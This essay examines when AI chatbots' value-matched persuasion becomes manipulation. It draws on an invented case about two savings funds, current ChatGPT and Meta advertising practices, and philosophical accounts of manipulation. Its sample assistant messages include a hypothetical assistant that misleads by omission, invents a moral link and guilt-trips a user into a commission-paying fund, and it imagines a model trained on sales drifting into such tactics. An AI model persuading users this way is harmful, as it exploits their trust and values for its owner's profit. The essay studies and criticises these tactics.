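# When value-matched persuasion by AI systems becomes manipulation

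## What value-matched persuasion is and how a commercial chatbot does it

Value-matched persuasion means choosing or framing arguments to fit what the recipient seems to value. For example, a fundraiser might ask a churchgoer and a trade unionist for the same donation, but talk to the churchgoer about stewardship and the trade unionist about fairness. The practice is as old as rhetoric, but AI chatbots change its scale and setting. A chatbot can learn what a person cares about over months of conversation, write an argument for that person alone, and reply to objections. OpenAI and Meta, which run two of the most widely used chatbots, also use people's conversations to choose advertisements for them. The companies that learn what users value may therefore also profit from what those users buy, which makes the distinction between honest value-matching and manipulation a practical question.

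### The basic terms

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change people's beliefs or choices by communicating with them. Rational persuasion is the narrower practice of offering reasons and leaving the other person to weigh them. Coercion uses force or threats that leave no acceptable alternative.

Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) distinguishes it from both coercion and rational persuasion, then discusses whether all other influence is manipulation. A workable definition is non-coercive influence that is defective as a way of moving a reasoning person. Philosophers disagree about whether the defect is concealment, an induced mistake or something else.

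In the encyclopedia's example, Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, but she plans to do another. After failing to persuade her with reasons, he might exaggerate the advantages, nag her, invoke what her friends will think, or make her feel guilty. People ordinarily call all of these tactics manipulation, but if Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulative. Whether a tactic is manipulative is a separate question from whether it is wrong, since some philosophers hold that manipulation can occasionally be justified.

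A value here means something a person treats as important across many different choices, such as thrift, loyalty, piety or duty to family. A preference is narrower, like wanting a window seat. The distinction isn't always clear. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement about ChatGPT's memory, uses "I'm vegetarian" as its example of a personal preference, but for many vegetarians it is a moral conviction. A chatbot picks up values and preferences in the same way.

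Targeting means choosing a message for a group, while tailoring means changing a message to fit one person. A bank that sends a family-themed letter to every customer with young children is targeting. If it rewrites the letter around one customer's worry about a daughter's tuition, it is tailoring.

### Two funds and four messages

An invented case will help to keep the arguments concrete. A person has €20,000 to invest for 20 years and asks an AI assistant where to put it. From earlier conversations the assistant has picked up that this user values thrift and feels a strong duty to family. There are two funds to choose from, and both grow at 5% a year before fees. Fund A charges 0.3% a year. Fund B charges 1.2% and pays the assistant's owner a commission. Subtracting each fee from the growth rate gives the final sums:

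- Fund A: €20,000 × 1.047²⁰ ≈ €50,100
- Fund B: €20,000 × 1.038²⁰ ≈ €42,200

The gap is about €7,900, close to 40% of the original stake, and it comes entirely from a fee difference of 0.9 percentage points a year. (The sum ignores tax and inflation and assumes that growth never varies. Real funds are messier.) The assistant might send any of these messages:

1. "You hate paying for nothing, and you want this money to reach your children. Fund A charges 0.3% a year. At 5% growth, that would leave them about €7,900 more after 20 years than Fund B would."
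2. "You want to build something for your children. At 5% growth, Fund B would turn your €20,000 into about €42,200 after fees, more than double."
3. "Fund B is the one good parents choose. Picking it is how you show your children that they come first."
4. "You've put off Fund B twice now. Your children are counting on you, and every week you hesitate is a week you've let them down."

Each message appeals to the same duty to family, so the appeal alone can't distinguish them. Message 1 is true and bears directly on the choice. Message 2 is also literally true, but it leaves out Fund A, the size of the fee and the commission. Message 3 asserts a link between Fund B and good parenting that doesn't exist; if anything, the duty to family is a reason to avoid Fund B. Message 4 says almost nothing about the fund and works by making the user feel bad about hesitating, even though hesitating is sensible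 in this case.

Message 2 is the hardest to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that selecting which true information to present is manipulative in itself, and gives the innocuous example of nutrition labels, which may lead people to choose food for health rather than taste. But every message leaves something out. Message 1, for example, doesn't mention that growth may fall short of 5%. A rule against omission would rule out nearly all advice, so if anything is wrong with message 2, it must be something more specific than omission.

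### From conversation to pitch

To write messages like these, an assistant needs information about the user. The user states some of it outright, and the rest accumulates. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. For many people, an inbox includes years of receipts. The language a person writes in is also a signal. Users no longer have to ask the system to remember something. In a process OpenAI calls dreaming, software works through many conversations in the background and keeps an updated summary, including preferences the user implied but never put as a request.

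Next, the chatbot infers the user's values, because people seldom state them. Someone who asks how to repair a boiler cheaply, compares supermarket prices and worries about a child's university costs probably cares about thrift and family. A language model given the summary can tailor its writing to this person without explicitly labelling them "thrifty". The inference can be wrong, and how often models get such traits right has to be measured. Users can check only part of this process. They can read and correct ChatGPT's memory summary, but OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details and that the sources listed under a personalised answer may not include every factor that shaped it.

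The next step is to choose a frame, meaning which aspect of the product to lead with. For Fund B, that could be family, the comfort of a well-known name, or not having to think about money again. Advertisers on ChatGPT already supply options for such choices. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* advises them to write many versions for each product, each with "a different angle", so that the system finds more occasions on which an ad may be relevant. That system still selects among finished texts, whereas Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, describe a pipeline that writes the text to order. A knowledge graph (a structured map of how things relate) links the user's traits to features of the product, a language model turns those links into advertising copy, and the system delivers the copy to people who match. They tested the writing stage on its own, outside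 any live advertising system. In the personalised part of the work, they matched ads to personality traits rather than values, though the same design would take values as input just as easily.

Some frame is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse every choice of frame. A surgeon has to describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, or at least put one of them first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers an analogy. Passengers in a packed subway car can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse Jones, who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door and make him late for the interview. Deliberate framing may likewise need different treatment from accidental framing.

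Unlike a poster or a letter, a chatbot can respond to objections after its opening pitch. If the user says that 1.2% sounds expensive, the assistant can concede the point and bring up Fund A, or it can reply that cheap things rarely last. The assistant also learns more about what the user cares about from each objection and uses that in its next reply.

The last step is learning from results. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* explains that advertisers can pay for views or clicks, or have their campaigns optimised towards conversions (sales and similar outcomes). The company picks among eligible ads by a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In its unweighted form, the top bidder wins and the runner-up's bid sets the price. Weighting by relevance means that a well-fitting ad can beat a higher bid. In the simplest version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, so a $3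 bid with a score of 2 beats a $5 bid with a score of 1. The seller of Fund B therefore has a direct financial reason to write an ad for thrifty parents.

Besides optimising which ad appears, a developer could train the conversational model itself on sales or user ratings, rewarding it whenever a conversation ended well for the company. Over many rounds the model would come to favour whatever wording worked, and if guilt worked, it could end up writing message 4 without anyone asking for it. OpenAI's account of its advertising describes optimising ad selection, not training the chat model in this way. According to its help page for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads run on separate systems from the chat model. OpenAI may use personal chats and remembered information to improve its models when the user's settings permit, but that is a much broader statement than saying it trains them on sales.

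### Product, reasons and tone

"Personalisation" covers at least three things. An assistant can adapt which product it recommends, which reasons it gives, or the tone in which it gives them. Arguments about personalisation go wrong when people confuse these.

OpenAI published before-and-after examples that show the first two separately. In one, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash control in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to check what is compatible. With memory of the user's camera, housing and flash units, it names a particular trigger that fits, so the product itself changes to suit the user. In another example, a user is planning a few free days in Singapore, and both versions of the itinerary include the same two conservatories at Gardens by the Bay. Without memory, ChatGPT includes them as part of the sightseeing.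 With memory, it makes the same recommendation but changes the reasons, calling the conservatories an obvious tourist pick that still suits this user because they are photogenic and air-conditioned.

In both examples the adaptation seems to help, but the fund case is more worrying. An assistant that lets the user's thrift decide the product will recommend Fund A, but if its owner wants to sell Fund B, it can hold the product fixed and adapt only the reasons. It then uses everything it has learned about the user to make Fund B sound right. The assistant could also adapt its tone, delivering message 2 briskly or tenderly, in the user's own dialect or in the voice of a bank manager, without changing the facts.

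### What commercial chatbots do now

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Adults on the Free and Go plans may see labelled ads below the chatbot's answers. The system matches ads to the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, to past chats, memory and earlier interactions with ads. Users who turn personalisation off may still see ads, but these are based only on the current chat and basic information such as language and general location. OpenAI states that advertisers never see the chats, that ads don't influence answers, and that none appear near conversations about health or politics. Personalised ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

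OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), addressed largely to marketers, presents conversation as attractive to sellers because users explain "what matters to them" along with their goals and constraints. Ads can also reflect users' broader interests and preferences where settings allow. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026) reported in the Korean outlet iNews24 that OpenAI was introducing a feature to fit ad copy to the context of the conversation. This would move ChatGPT's advertising from selecting messages towards tailoring them.

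Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise content and ads in most regions since 16 December 2025. A chat about hiking may lead to ads for hiking boots. Meta (2025) says it does not show ads based on conversations about topics such as religious views, political views, philosophical beliefs and health. This list covers the most obviously value-laden subjects but does not include thrift or duty to family.

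ChatGPT also displays products when a question suggests that the user wants to buy something, and OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* says these results "are not ads". Search Engine Land's *How ChatGPT search ranks products and merchants* reported in 2025, from OpenAI's documentation, that saved memories and custom instructions may affect which products appear. Since 13 November 2026, some users can also let an agent complete purchases, which they approve one by one, through a payment service that OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes. The service is currently open only to Pro subscribers in the United States, who see no ads, so no account yet has both advertising and agent payment.

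None of these products works like the assistant in the fund case, which recommends a fund in its own voice while its owner collects a commission. The closest is probably the Sponsored Agent, which OpenAI began testing with selected American advertisers in September 2026. A user who clicks on an ad can start a labelled conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that users can "explain what matters to them" and ask follow-up questions. OpenAI keeps this conversation separate from the original chat, so the agent presumably learns what the user values from what the user types to it. Financial firms can advertise on ChatGPT if they meet stricter eligibility rules, so the seller of Fund B could in principle sponsor an agent, which would learn about the children from the thrifty parent.

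## The case that appealing to a person's own values is legitimate

The user in the fund case would have little reason to object to message 1. It appealed to thrift and the children's future, and both do favour Fund A. A defence of value-matched persuasion can start by asking what makes that message acceptable.

Appealing to a person's values can be legitimate partly because those values help determine what counts as a reason for that person. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, define a reason as a fact that actually counts in favour of someone adopting an attitude. Many facts count for one person but not for another. For example, the fact that a soup contains no meat gives a vegetarian a reason to order it but matters little to most other diners. A waiter who mentions it only to the vegetarian is tailoring his pitch, and she is better informed as a result.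 He would help her less by giving every table the same speech about the chef's awards.

Another argument is that appealing to a person's own values respects them. Stevens and Clayton, in *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*, think persuasion is generally preferable to threats, incentives and nudges (small changes to the way a choice is presented), because it leaves people free to see for themselves that the reasons are weighty. People can only weigh reasons using the values they have. An adviser who finds out what someone cares about and argues from there at least treats that person as having a point of view, unlike one who follows a standard sales script.

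Since some frame is unavoidable, the user's own priorities seem a less arbitrary guide than the order of the brochure. Talk of children stirs feelings, but that doesn't matter much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that moral persuasion often works partly through feeling. Someone who invokes the Golden Rule asks the listener to imagine being on the receiving end, and hardly anyone would call all such appeals manipulative.

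### Arguing from premises one does not hold

People care more about whether a speaker believes what an argument assumes when the subject is politics or religion than when a waiter recommends a meat dish. This matters for moral reframing, which means arguing for a position from moral values held by people who usually reject it. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to use moral reframing*, describe an experiment in which the psychologists Feinberg and Willer rewrote environmental messages around purity, a value that American conservatives tend to stress more than liberals do. The messages focused on contamination and the need to clean it up, and they brought conservatives' environmental attitudes level with those of liberals. An environmentalist who doesn't care about purity could have written the same messages, which raises the question of whether that would have been honest.

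The philosopher John Rawls proposed rules for arguing from another person's values in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). His main concern was how citizens of different faiths can justify laws to one another, and he thought that on fundamental questions they should offer grounds that others could reasonably accept. As a supplement, he allowed what he called conjecture, in which one citizen argues from what she believes, or guesses, to be another's basic doctrine and tries to show him that it supports liberal democracy after all. Rawls required conjecture to be "sincere and not manipulative". She must explain her intentions and say openly that she does not assert the premises. Her purpose is to clear up a misunderstanding, which may be partly hers.

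A chatbot could follow the same rules. In the fund case it might write: "From your earlier questions, I'm guessing that thrift and your children's future matter to you. If so, the lower fee is a strong reason to choose Fund A. If I've misread you, tell me." Stating the guess openly lets the user reject it.

*The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (Schwartzman, 2012) defends the practice against charges of insincerity and cultural imperialism, and against doubts about whether its practitioners have the authority to interpret someone else's beliefs. *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour* (Wong, 2018) refers readers to Schwartzman's fuller treatment of insincerity and adds a short defence. Wong argues that hiding a view is insincere but already having one is not, since almost everyone enters an argument with one. Wong therefore asks speakers to disclose what they actually believe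 and to be ready to change their minds, even about the conclusion they came to defend.

Wong's example is a speech that Bernie Sanders, a secular Jew then running for the Democratic presidential nomination, gave to about 12,000 people at the evangelical Liberty University in 2015. Sanders quoted Matthew and Amos to argue that Christians should find vast inequality intolerable, and told the audience that he was not a theologian or an expert on the Bible. He persuaded few of the conservative students, but some appreciated his candour and a few came to support him.

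Stevens and Clayton, whose earlier work Wong was criticising, accept his account of what sincere conjecture requires but doubt that listeners will see it as sincere. Listeners may suspect bias, or find it arrogant for an outsider to lecture them on their own faith, and admitting "I don't believe this myself" can make them more suspicious. They add that Sanders had an easier task than a Muslim or an atheist would have had, because Judaism and Christianity share so much. Their objection is that conjecture may fail to persuade, which does not make it dishonest.

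Wong's second requirement is harder for a commercial system to meet. If an assistant's owner has decided in advance that every conversation must end at Fund B, the assistant is not open to the other answer, however much it discloses. Badano and Nuti (2019), in *The limits of conjecture*, report a related condition from the political theorist Andrew March, a non-Muslim who argues that liberal citizenship is compatible with Islam. March holds that a speaker must sincerely find the proposed reading of the other person's doctrine plausible. Nobody who had compared the fees could sincerely think that a duty to one's children favours Fund B.

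Badano and Nuti are sceptical of conjecture as a means of persuasion, partly because so few people can do it well. Language models may weaken that objection, since they can draw on the scriptures and commentaries of many traditions. But Badano and Nuti also point out that most people don't hold anything like a worked-out, consistent doctrine. If a shopper values both thrift and generosity, a seller can appeal to whichever one leads to the sale.

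### Whether the persuader must accept the reasons

The political theorist Keith Dowding sets a stricter standard than Rawls, who lets a speaker argue from premises she does not hold as long as she says so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dowding's ideal conditions for persuasion in a deliberative democracy prohibit appeals to reasons that the persuader does not accept and to emotions that the persuader does not share. Under these conditions, an environmentalist who does not care about purity could not appeal to it.

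It isn't obvious what this could mean for an AI system, because people disagree about whether a language model accepts anything. One option is to ask whether the people who deploy the assistant would stand behind its reasons. Another is to look at the assistant's behaviour. Suppose an assistant mentions family duty whenever that can make Fund B sound attractive, and drops the subject whenever family duty favours Fund A. It isn't treating family duty as a reason, whatever is going on inside the model. A tester could check for this by moving the commission from one fund to the other, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the arguments change.

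"Accept" is also ambiguous. A waiter who eats meat doesn't accept "it contains no meat" as a reason for himself to order the soup, but he does accept that it is a reason for his vegetarian guest. If Dowding's condition always required persuaders to accept the reason for themselves, it would forbid much ordinary good advice. This stricter reading makes more sense in the setting for which Dowding proposed the condition. Laws bind everyone, so citizens can fairly expect one another to accept for themselves the reasons they give. Rawls similarly denied that giving each group its own justification amounts to a public justification. A choice of savings fund binds almost nobody else, so the looser reading seems enough in that case. It requires the persuader to believe that the fact is a reason for this user, given what the user values.

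Ordinary people seem to be drawn to both standards. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals to imagine running a workshop for conservatives on environmental policy and to choose between a message in conservative terms and one in liberal terms. Most (73%) chose the conservative message, mainly because they expected it to work better. Those who rejected it wanted to stay true to their own beliefs and values, which is close to Dowding's view. But participants on the whole felt that the liberal message better preserved their integrity, whichever one they had chosen.

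They also describe earlier work by Feinberg and Willer, who found that fewer than 10% of people appealed to their opponents' values without prompting. When Feinberg and Willer showed a new group both kinds of text, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives judged the one reframed to fit the opponents' values more effective. Of those who did, 80% of the liberals and 94% of the conservatives said they would use it, which is about half of all the liberals and four-fifths of all the conservatives in the group.

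These are people's judgments of their own conduct, and an audience might be harsher or more forgiving. Stevens and Clayton predicted the perceptions of bias and arrogance they describe but did not measure them. The discomfort still matters for AI. It keeps some human persuaders from reframing, and most of the rest don't think of it. But a company can have a model reframe every message it sends without anyone having to feel false.

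### Defences of manipulation and of advertising

A defender might also accept that appealing to a person's own values can be manipulation, but deny that the label decides much about whether it is legitimate. Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that manipulation is "not even typically bad", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. On his view, the concept has no sharp boundary. Acts resemble the paradigm cases to different degrees, and manipulation has a bad name because its most extreme examples are bad. Milder instances are common, such as using a little non-rational influence to calm a nervous guest's insecurities so that the evening goes better. Cohen thinks human relations depend on such influence, so it would be odd to regard manipulation as inherently bad.

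If he is right, calling an assistant's warm mention of the children "manipulative" doesn't show that anything is wrong with it. That gives the defence only limited help, because, as the encyclopedia observes, a morally neutral definition still leaves the question of why the wrongful cases are wrong. Cohen thinks an influence is more manipulative when, among other things, it exploits psychological vulnerabilities, lacks transparency or has effects that the target doesn't want. A sales pitch can do all three. Easing a guest's nerves benefits both people, whereas steering a user into a fund that costs €7,900 more benefits one side.

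Philosophers have had a similar debate about advertising. In 1958, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called it "the manipulation of consumer desire" and compared its targets to a man whom demons make crave silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that advertising in fact very seldom manipulates people or undermines their autonomy. In 1997, Michael Phillips granted that some advertising is manipulative but collected a large body of evidence that its critics vastly overestimate its power.

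Both are claims of fact about the advertising of their time, which mostly addressed crowds and couldn't reply to them. Whether they hold for a chatbot that remembers its user depends on how much tailoring adds to persuasion. Whatever the measurements show, Phillips's argument is also limited because weak influence can still be objectionable, as a guilt trip is even when the target laughs it off.

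### Objections to the defence

Some jostling on a subway is inevitable, but that doesn't excuse Jones for deliberately shoving a rival out of the door. Likewise, the inevitability of framing doesn't excuse every deliberate frame. But the analogy doesn't refute the argument from reasons, because Jones gave his rival no reason to get off the train. An adviser who leads with the fee because her client is thrifty also acts deliberately, but she puts first a fact that the client would want to know. Defenders would do better to defend the basis on which the persuader picks the frame than to argue that framing is inevitable.

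Mitchell and Douglas raise a more serious difficulty. They argue that persuasion can be wrongful even when it consists entirely of good reasons. They count something as rational persuasion if the speaker gets the listener to adopt an attitude only by giving reasons for it, succeeds because the listener recognises those reasons, and intends all of this. They list features that make influence wrong unless something outweighs them: interfering with autonomy, inducing a mistake, treating the target as less than an equal, causing harm, or coming from someone who lacks the standing to exert it. Rational persuasion can have any of these features.

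Mitchell and Douglas take their main example from the philosopher Claudia Mills. A politician talks about jobs in a blue-collar neighbourhood. He saves his support for gay rights for a talk to a gay and lesbian group, where he doesn't mention his planned cuts to AIDS research. Mills finds this acceptable because nobody can cover every policy at every event, and it is reasonable to concentrate on what each audience thinks most important. Mitchell and Douglas reply that he avoids gay rights in the blue-collar neighbourhood because the subject would lose him votes, even though the conservative voters there may care about it as much as about jobs. They argue that he misleads both audiences and arguably uses them as tools.

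*A Too Intimate Internet* (Mitchell, 2024) uses a rule of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice to explain how true statements can mislead. The rule is that speakers should be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires, and listeners assume that speakers are following it. If a driver asks me the way to the station and I name the right road without mentioning that it is one-way in the wrong direction, I have told the truth but misled the driver. Mitchell imagines a candidate, Peter, who uses only honest, evidence-based arguments but shows each voter just the ones likely to persuade that voter. Voters mistake this selection for his whole case. Peter can't justify the omissions as brevity, because his campaign sends each voter as many messages as it would have sent anyway.

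Mitchell extends the point to companies advertising their products. It seems weaker there, since most people don't expect a labelled advertisement to mention the competition. It is stronger for an assistant answering a question in its own voice, because the user has asked for advice and the assistant has room to mention alternatives.

Whether an appeal is legitimate also depends on the persuader's standing to make it. In another of Mitchell and Douglas's cases, Bertha has just learned that she is pregnant and is unsure whether to continue the pregnancy. Alice, an acquaintance, presses her with excellent arguments for one option. Even if Alice is right, she may be out of place, because Bertha didn't ask, hasn't had time to think and barely knows her. Similarly, a person who asks an assistant about funds has invited advice about funds, but it is much less clear that they have invited comments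 on how good a parent they are.

A reply to Mitchell and Douglas, *Toxic online environments are what makes rational persuasion* (2024), blames the setting. When people can't judge the strength of the arguments on each side of a question, such as what makes a diet healthy, something as minor as which side they hear first may decide which one they believe. If so, a chatbot has an advantage unrelated to the quality of its reasons, because it is often the first adviser a user consults.

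Moral framing may also have side effects. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* (2022) reports three experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American adults. Participants read moral or nonmoral arguments against crime-surveillance technologies and hiring algorithms, or control messages. Both kinds of argument persuaded people, but the moral ones also made them less willing to compromise and led them to base their attitudes more on right and wrong, an effect called moralisation. The nonmoral arguments reduced moralisation. Exploratory analyses suggested that anger and disgust may drive moralisation, while seeing the technologies as financially costly may reduce it.

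This is good evidence that a moral appeal can do more than change a person's conclusion. But it comes from policy disputes, where people may need to compromise with opponents, and choosing a savings fund involves no such compromise. The nearest commercial equivalent would be a customer who stays with a product out of loyalty even when the fee goes up. That is speculation, but it gives a persuader some reason to prefer a plain argument about cost when that is enough to persuade, as the experiments suggest it often is.

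### The four messages

Message 1 is legitimate on all these points. It gives facts that favour Fund A for someone who is thrifty and wants to provide for children, and it names the alternative. It omits the risk of slower growth, but this matters little because the risk affects both funds and doesn't change which is cheaper. The assistant can give this advice honestly without having children or caring about money.

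Message 3 appeals to a value without giving a reason. It also frames a question about fees as a test of character, and this moral framing might make the user reluctant to reconsider. The defence of value-matching applies to arguments based on a person's values, so it doesn't cover this message, which only mentions them.

Message 4 has the same fault and also pressures the user, who asked where to invest and got a reprimand. Even Cohen's permissive view doesn't justify the message, because it exploits a vulnerability without easing social friction.

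That leaves message 2, in which every statement is true and the user really holds the value it appeals to. A defender who required only true facts and real values would have to approve it. Those requirements aren't enough because, by Grice's rule, someone who asks where to put €20,000 assumes that the assistant would mention Fund A, which has the same growth and a quarter of the fee. The assistant leaves it out because mentioning it would lose the sale. If the message included Fund A and its fee, the appeal to the children would be an argument for Fund A.

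## The views that manipulation is hidden influence or induced error

Grice's rule explains how message 2 misleads, but it doesn't help with message 4, which contains hardly any information. Most people would call both messages manipulative, so a definition should ideally cover both. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, where the person doesn't see how the influence works. Others define it as induced error, where the person ends up with a belief, feeling or choice that is wrong by some standard.

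### Influence that the target doesn't notice

The political theorist Alan Ware proposed an early version of the concealment view in 1981. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ware thought that manipulated people don't know or understand how someone is influencing them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) developed an influential version for digital technology in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.

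Concealment separates manipulation from both persuasion and coercion. People who give reasons or make threats do so openly, whereas people who are manipulated typically discover it later, if ever, and then feel played. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one form of manipulation. For example, a man who wants his partner to clean the house might falsely tell her that her mother is coming to visit. She then makes a sensible decision based on a false belief. Manipulators can also work covertly on emotions or on mental shortcuts such as the tendency to copy other people's choices.

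This view understandably appeals to people who study data-driven tailoring. Companies can find a person's weak points in records of their online activity. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or useless. (Facebook said it never used this information to target ads.) Digital services can then adjust what each person sees from moment to moment, and people stop noticing tools they use every day. A chatbot user also sees only one reply and none of the others the system might have written.

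Not every targeted ad is manipulative on this view. Susser and colleagues see little to worry about when a health website shows its visitors a doctor's contact details. They would object if the doctor were a psychiatrist whose ads reached only people who seemed depressed, at the hours when they probably felt worst. Those ads would be covert and would exploit a weakness. Message 1 draws on old conversations that the user may have forgotten, but it is not covert, because it states the user's two values openly. Nor does it exploit a weakness, since disliking high fees is not a weakness.

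Susser and colleagues think covert influence harms autonomy, roughly the capacity to decide for reasons one recognises as one's own. People can't weigh or reject an influence they can't see. They think this harm remains even when the manipulator steers someone towards that person's own goals. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. They want empirical evidence that manipulative technology reduces autonomy, rather than an argument that it must do so by definition.

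It is also unclear what has to be hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, lists the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and the way the message came about as candidates. If hiding how the message came about were enough, all unlabeled AI-written text would be manipulative, which seems far too broad. The philosopher Alan Strudler suggests a more useful test. In a passage that the encyclopedia quotes, he describes manipulation as working through a chain of events that succeeds "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Message 2 seems to fit, because most users would look at the similar fund with a quarter of the fee if they learned that the assistant had left it out.

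Another version of the view requires only that the intention be hidden. Radim Belohrad, quoted in the encyclopedia, holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. In the fund case, the user can see that the assistant is recommending Fund B and may notice the sentimental tone, but doesn't know that the owner earns a commission.

Whitfield defends a related definition for politics in *On the concept of political manipulation* (2020). A manipulator tries to make people want or do something other than what the manipulator thinks they already want, using methods that keep the manipulator's intentions obscure and deniable. This definition fits a campaign that tries to change voters' minds, but it fits the fund case less well, because a user who asks where to put €20,000 has no settled preference between the funds. It would apply only if the user's general wish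 to avoid waste counted as the preference the assistant was working against.

### Nagging, guilt trips and the replies

A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim, yet people commonly call nagging manipulative. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), collects several similar counterexamples. In one, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". She feels guilty and cancels. In another, from Moti Gorin, Adams is competing for a promotion with Wilson, a recovering alcoholic. Adams openly tries to make Wilson relapse, and succeeds, by drinking in front of Wilson, offering drinks and praising drunkenness.

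Klenk adds a case of targeted advertising. Zaire works in online marketing and knows why she starts seeing ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She has no plans for children and tries to ignore the ads, but she begins to have doubts. Klenk considers her manipulated even though she understands the targeting and the profit motive.

Susser and colleagues reply that overt guilt trips are usually failed attempts at covert ones. Once people know about the attempt, they can take it into account like any other influence. This is plausible for a clumsy salesman, but not for Mike, whose guilt trip is plain from the start and succeeds anyway. Zaire is a weaker counterexample, because she knows that the ads target her but may not know how seeing them repeatedly is changing what she wants. A defender of the hidden-influence view could say that this effect is hidden from her.

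Whitfield's answer to such cases is that manipulators need only plausible deniability about their intentions. The encyclopedia questions whether this is enough, since nagging works even when its purpose is undeniable. Whitfield's answer is more convincing in commerce, where a seller's aim can be obvious while the motive is hidden. Anyone can see that message 4 is meant to sell Fund B, but the user can't see that the owner would earn more from that sale than from a sale of Fund A.

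Klenk also argues that the concealment view wrongly makes manipulation depend on the target rather than the manipulator. Suppose a car salesman tries to exploit a buyer's pride by asking what her colleagues will think when they see her in the car. On the concealment view, he manipulates her only if she doesn't see through this, although his behavior is the same either way. Klenk fears that this view makes victims responsible for staying alert and encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining sellers.

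Part of this objection seems too strong. Susser and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful manipulation, so they can still criticise the salesman for trying, just as people criticise a liar whom nobody believes. They also don't leave the problem to the public. They call for limits on digital surveillance and argue that notifying people is not enough, because people would also need to know who is manipulating them, how and why. The counterexamples are harder to answer, and suggest that manipulation often involves concealment but doesn't require it.

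### Bad reasons and induced mistakes

Claudia Mills, whose 1995 article the encyclopedia quotes, thinks that manipulators knowingly offer bad reasons "disguised as good." They treat reasons as tools for producing an effect, and a bad reason may work as well as a good one. Message 3 is a clear example because its claim about good parents only looks like a reason.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) extends the idea beyond reasons. He compares manipulating a person to adjusting their psychological levers, and he names three: belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has ideal settings, and to manipulate someone is to try to move their levers away from those settings.

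Ideally, beliefs are true and people attend to them when they are relevant, so someone can manipulate with the truth. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago draws Othello's attention to facts that prove nothing about his wife, and Noggle counts this as manipulation even when the facts are real. He also counts flooding someone with trivia that crowds out what matters and, in a footnote, deliberately omitting relevant information. His example of omission is a charity that collects for a good cause without mentioning that it spends a very high percentage of donations on overheads, including large salaries.

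Like the charity's appeal, Message 2 leaves out the comparison that would settle the choice. Noggle's rule is narrower than a ban on omission, because it covers only relevant facts. He admits that nobody has a procedure for deciding what is relevant. The lack of one hardly matters in the fund case, but it would matter in a choice between two careers.

Ideal desires match what people believe they have most reason to do. On Noggle's view, tempting a dieter with cake is therefore manipulative, even if the dieter believes nothing false about cake. Ideal emotions fit the facts and draw attention to what is important. Noggle imagines a couple, Jack and Jill, deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is worried about layoffs at work, and Jack mentions them to make her anxious enough to give in. Her anxiety may be reasonable, but it is irrelevant to which family they should visit. Message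 4 likewise uses a real concern for the children to stop the user from comparing fees. The guilt is also inappropriate in itself, since taking time over €20,000 doesn't let anyone down.

Barnhill's 2014 definition is close to Noggle's but adds a condition about self-interest. As the encyclopedia quotes it, the person influenced must fall short of these ideals in ways that are typically against her interest, or likely to be in the present context. This condition could exclude a case where a friend inflates someone's confidence before a job interview, if such overconfidence usually helps. It doesn't exclude message 2, which works against the user's interest.

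Other philosophers focus on how influence relates to reasons. Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". On one reading, influence tracks reasons if it would change when the reasons changed. If Fund B raised its fee to 3%, an honest adviser would recommend it even less, while an assistant whose owner had set it up to sell Fund B would keep praising the fund. On Gorin's view, a manipulator can happen to offer a good argument, and the target can reason well throughout.

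In 2025, Massimo Renzo argued that manipulators rely on the target's ability to reason. On his account, they exploit people's capacity to act on reasons in order to undermine their efforts to respond to the reasons they have. Message 2 illustrates this. The user wants to provide for the children, sees that Fund B more than doubles the money and draws a sensible conclusion from the information given. A user who thought less carefully about family duty might be harder to steer. For Renzo, this is a special way of using people, because it makes their deliberation serve someone else's ends.

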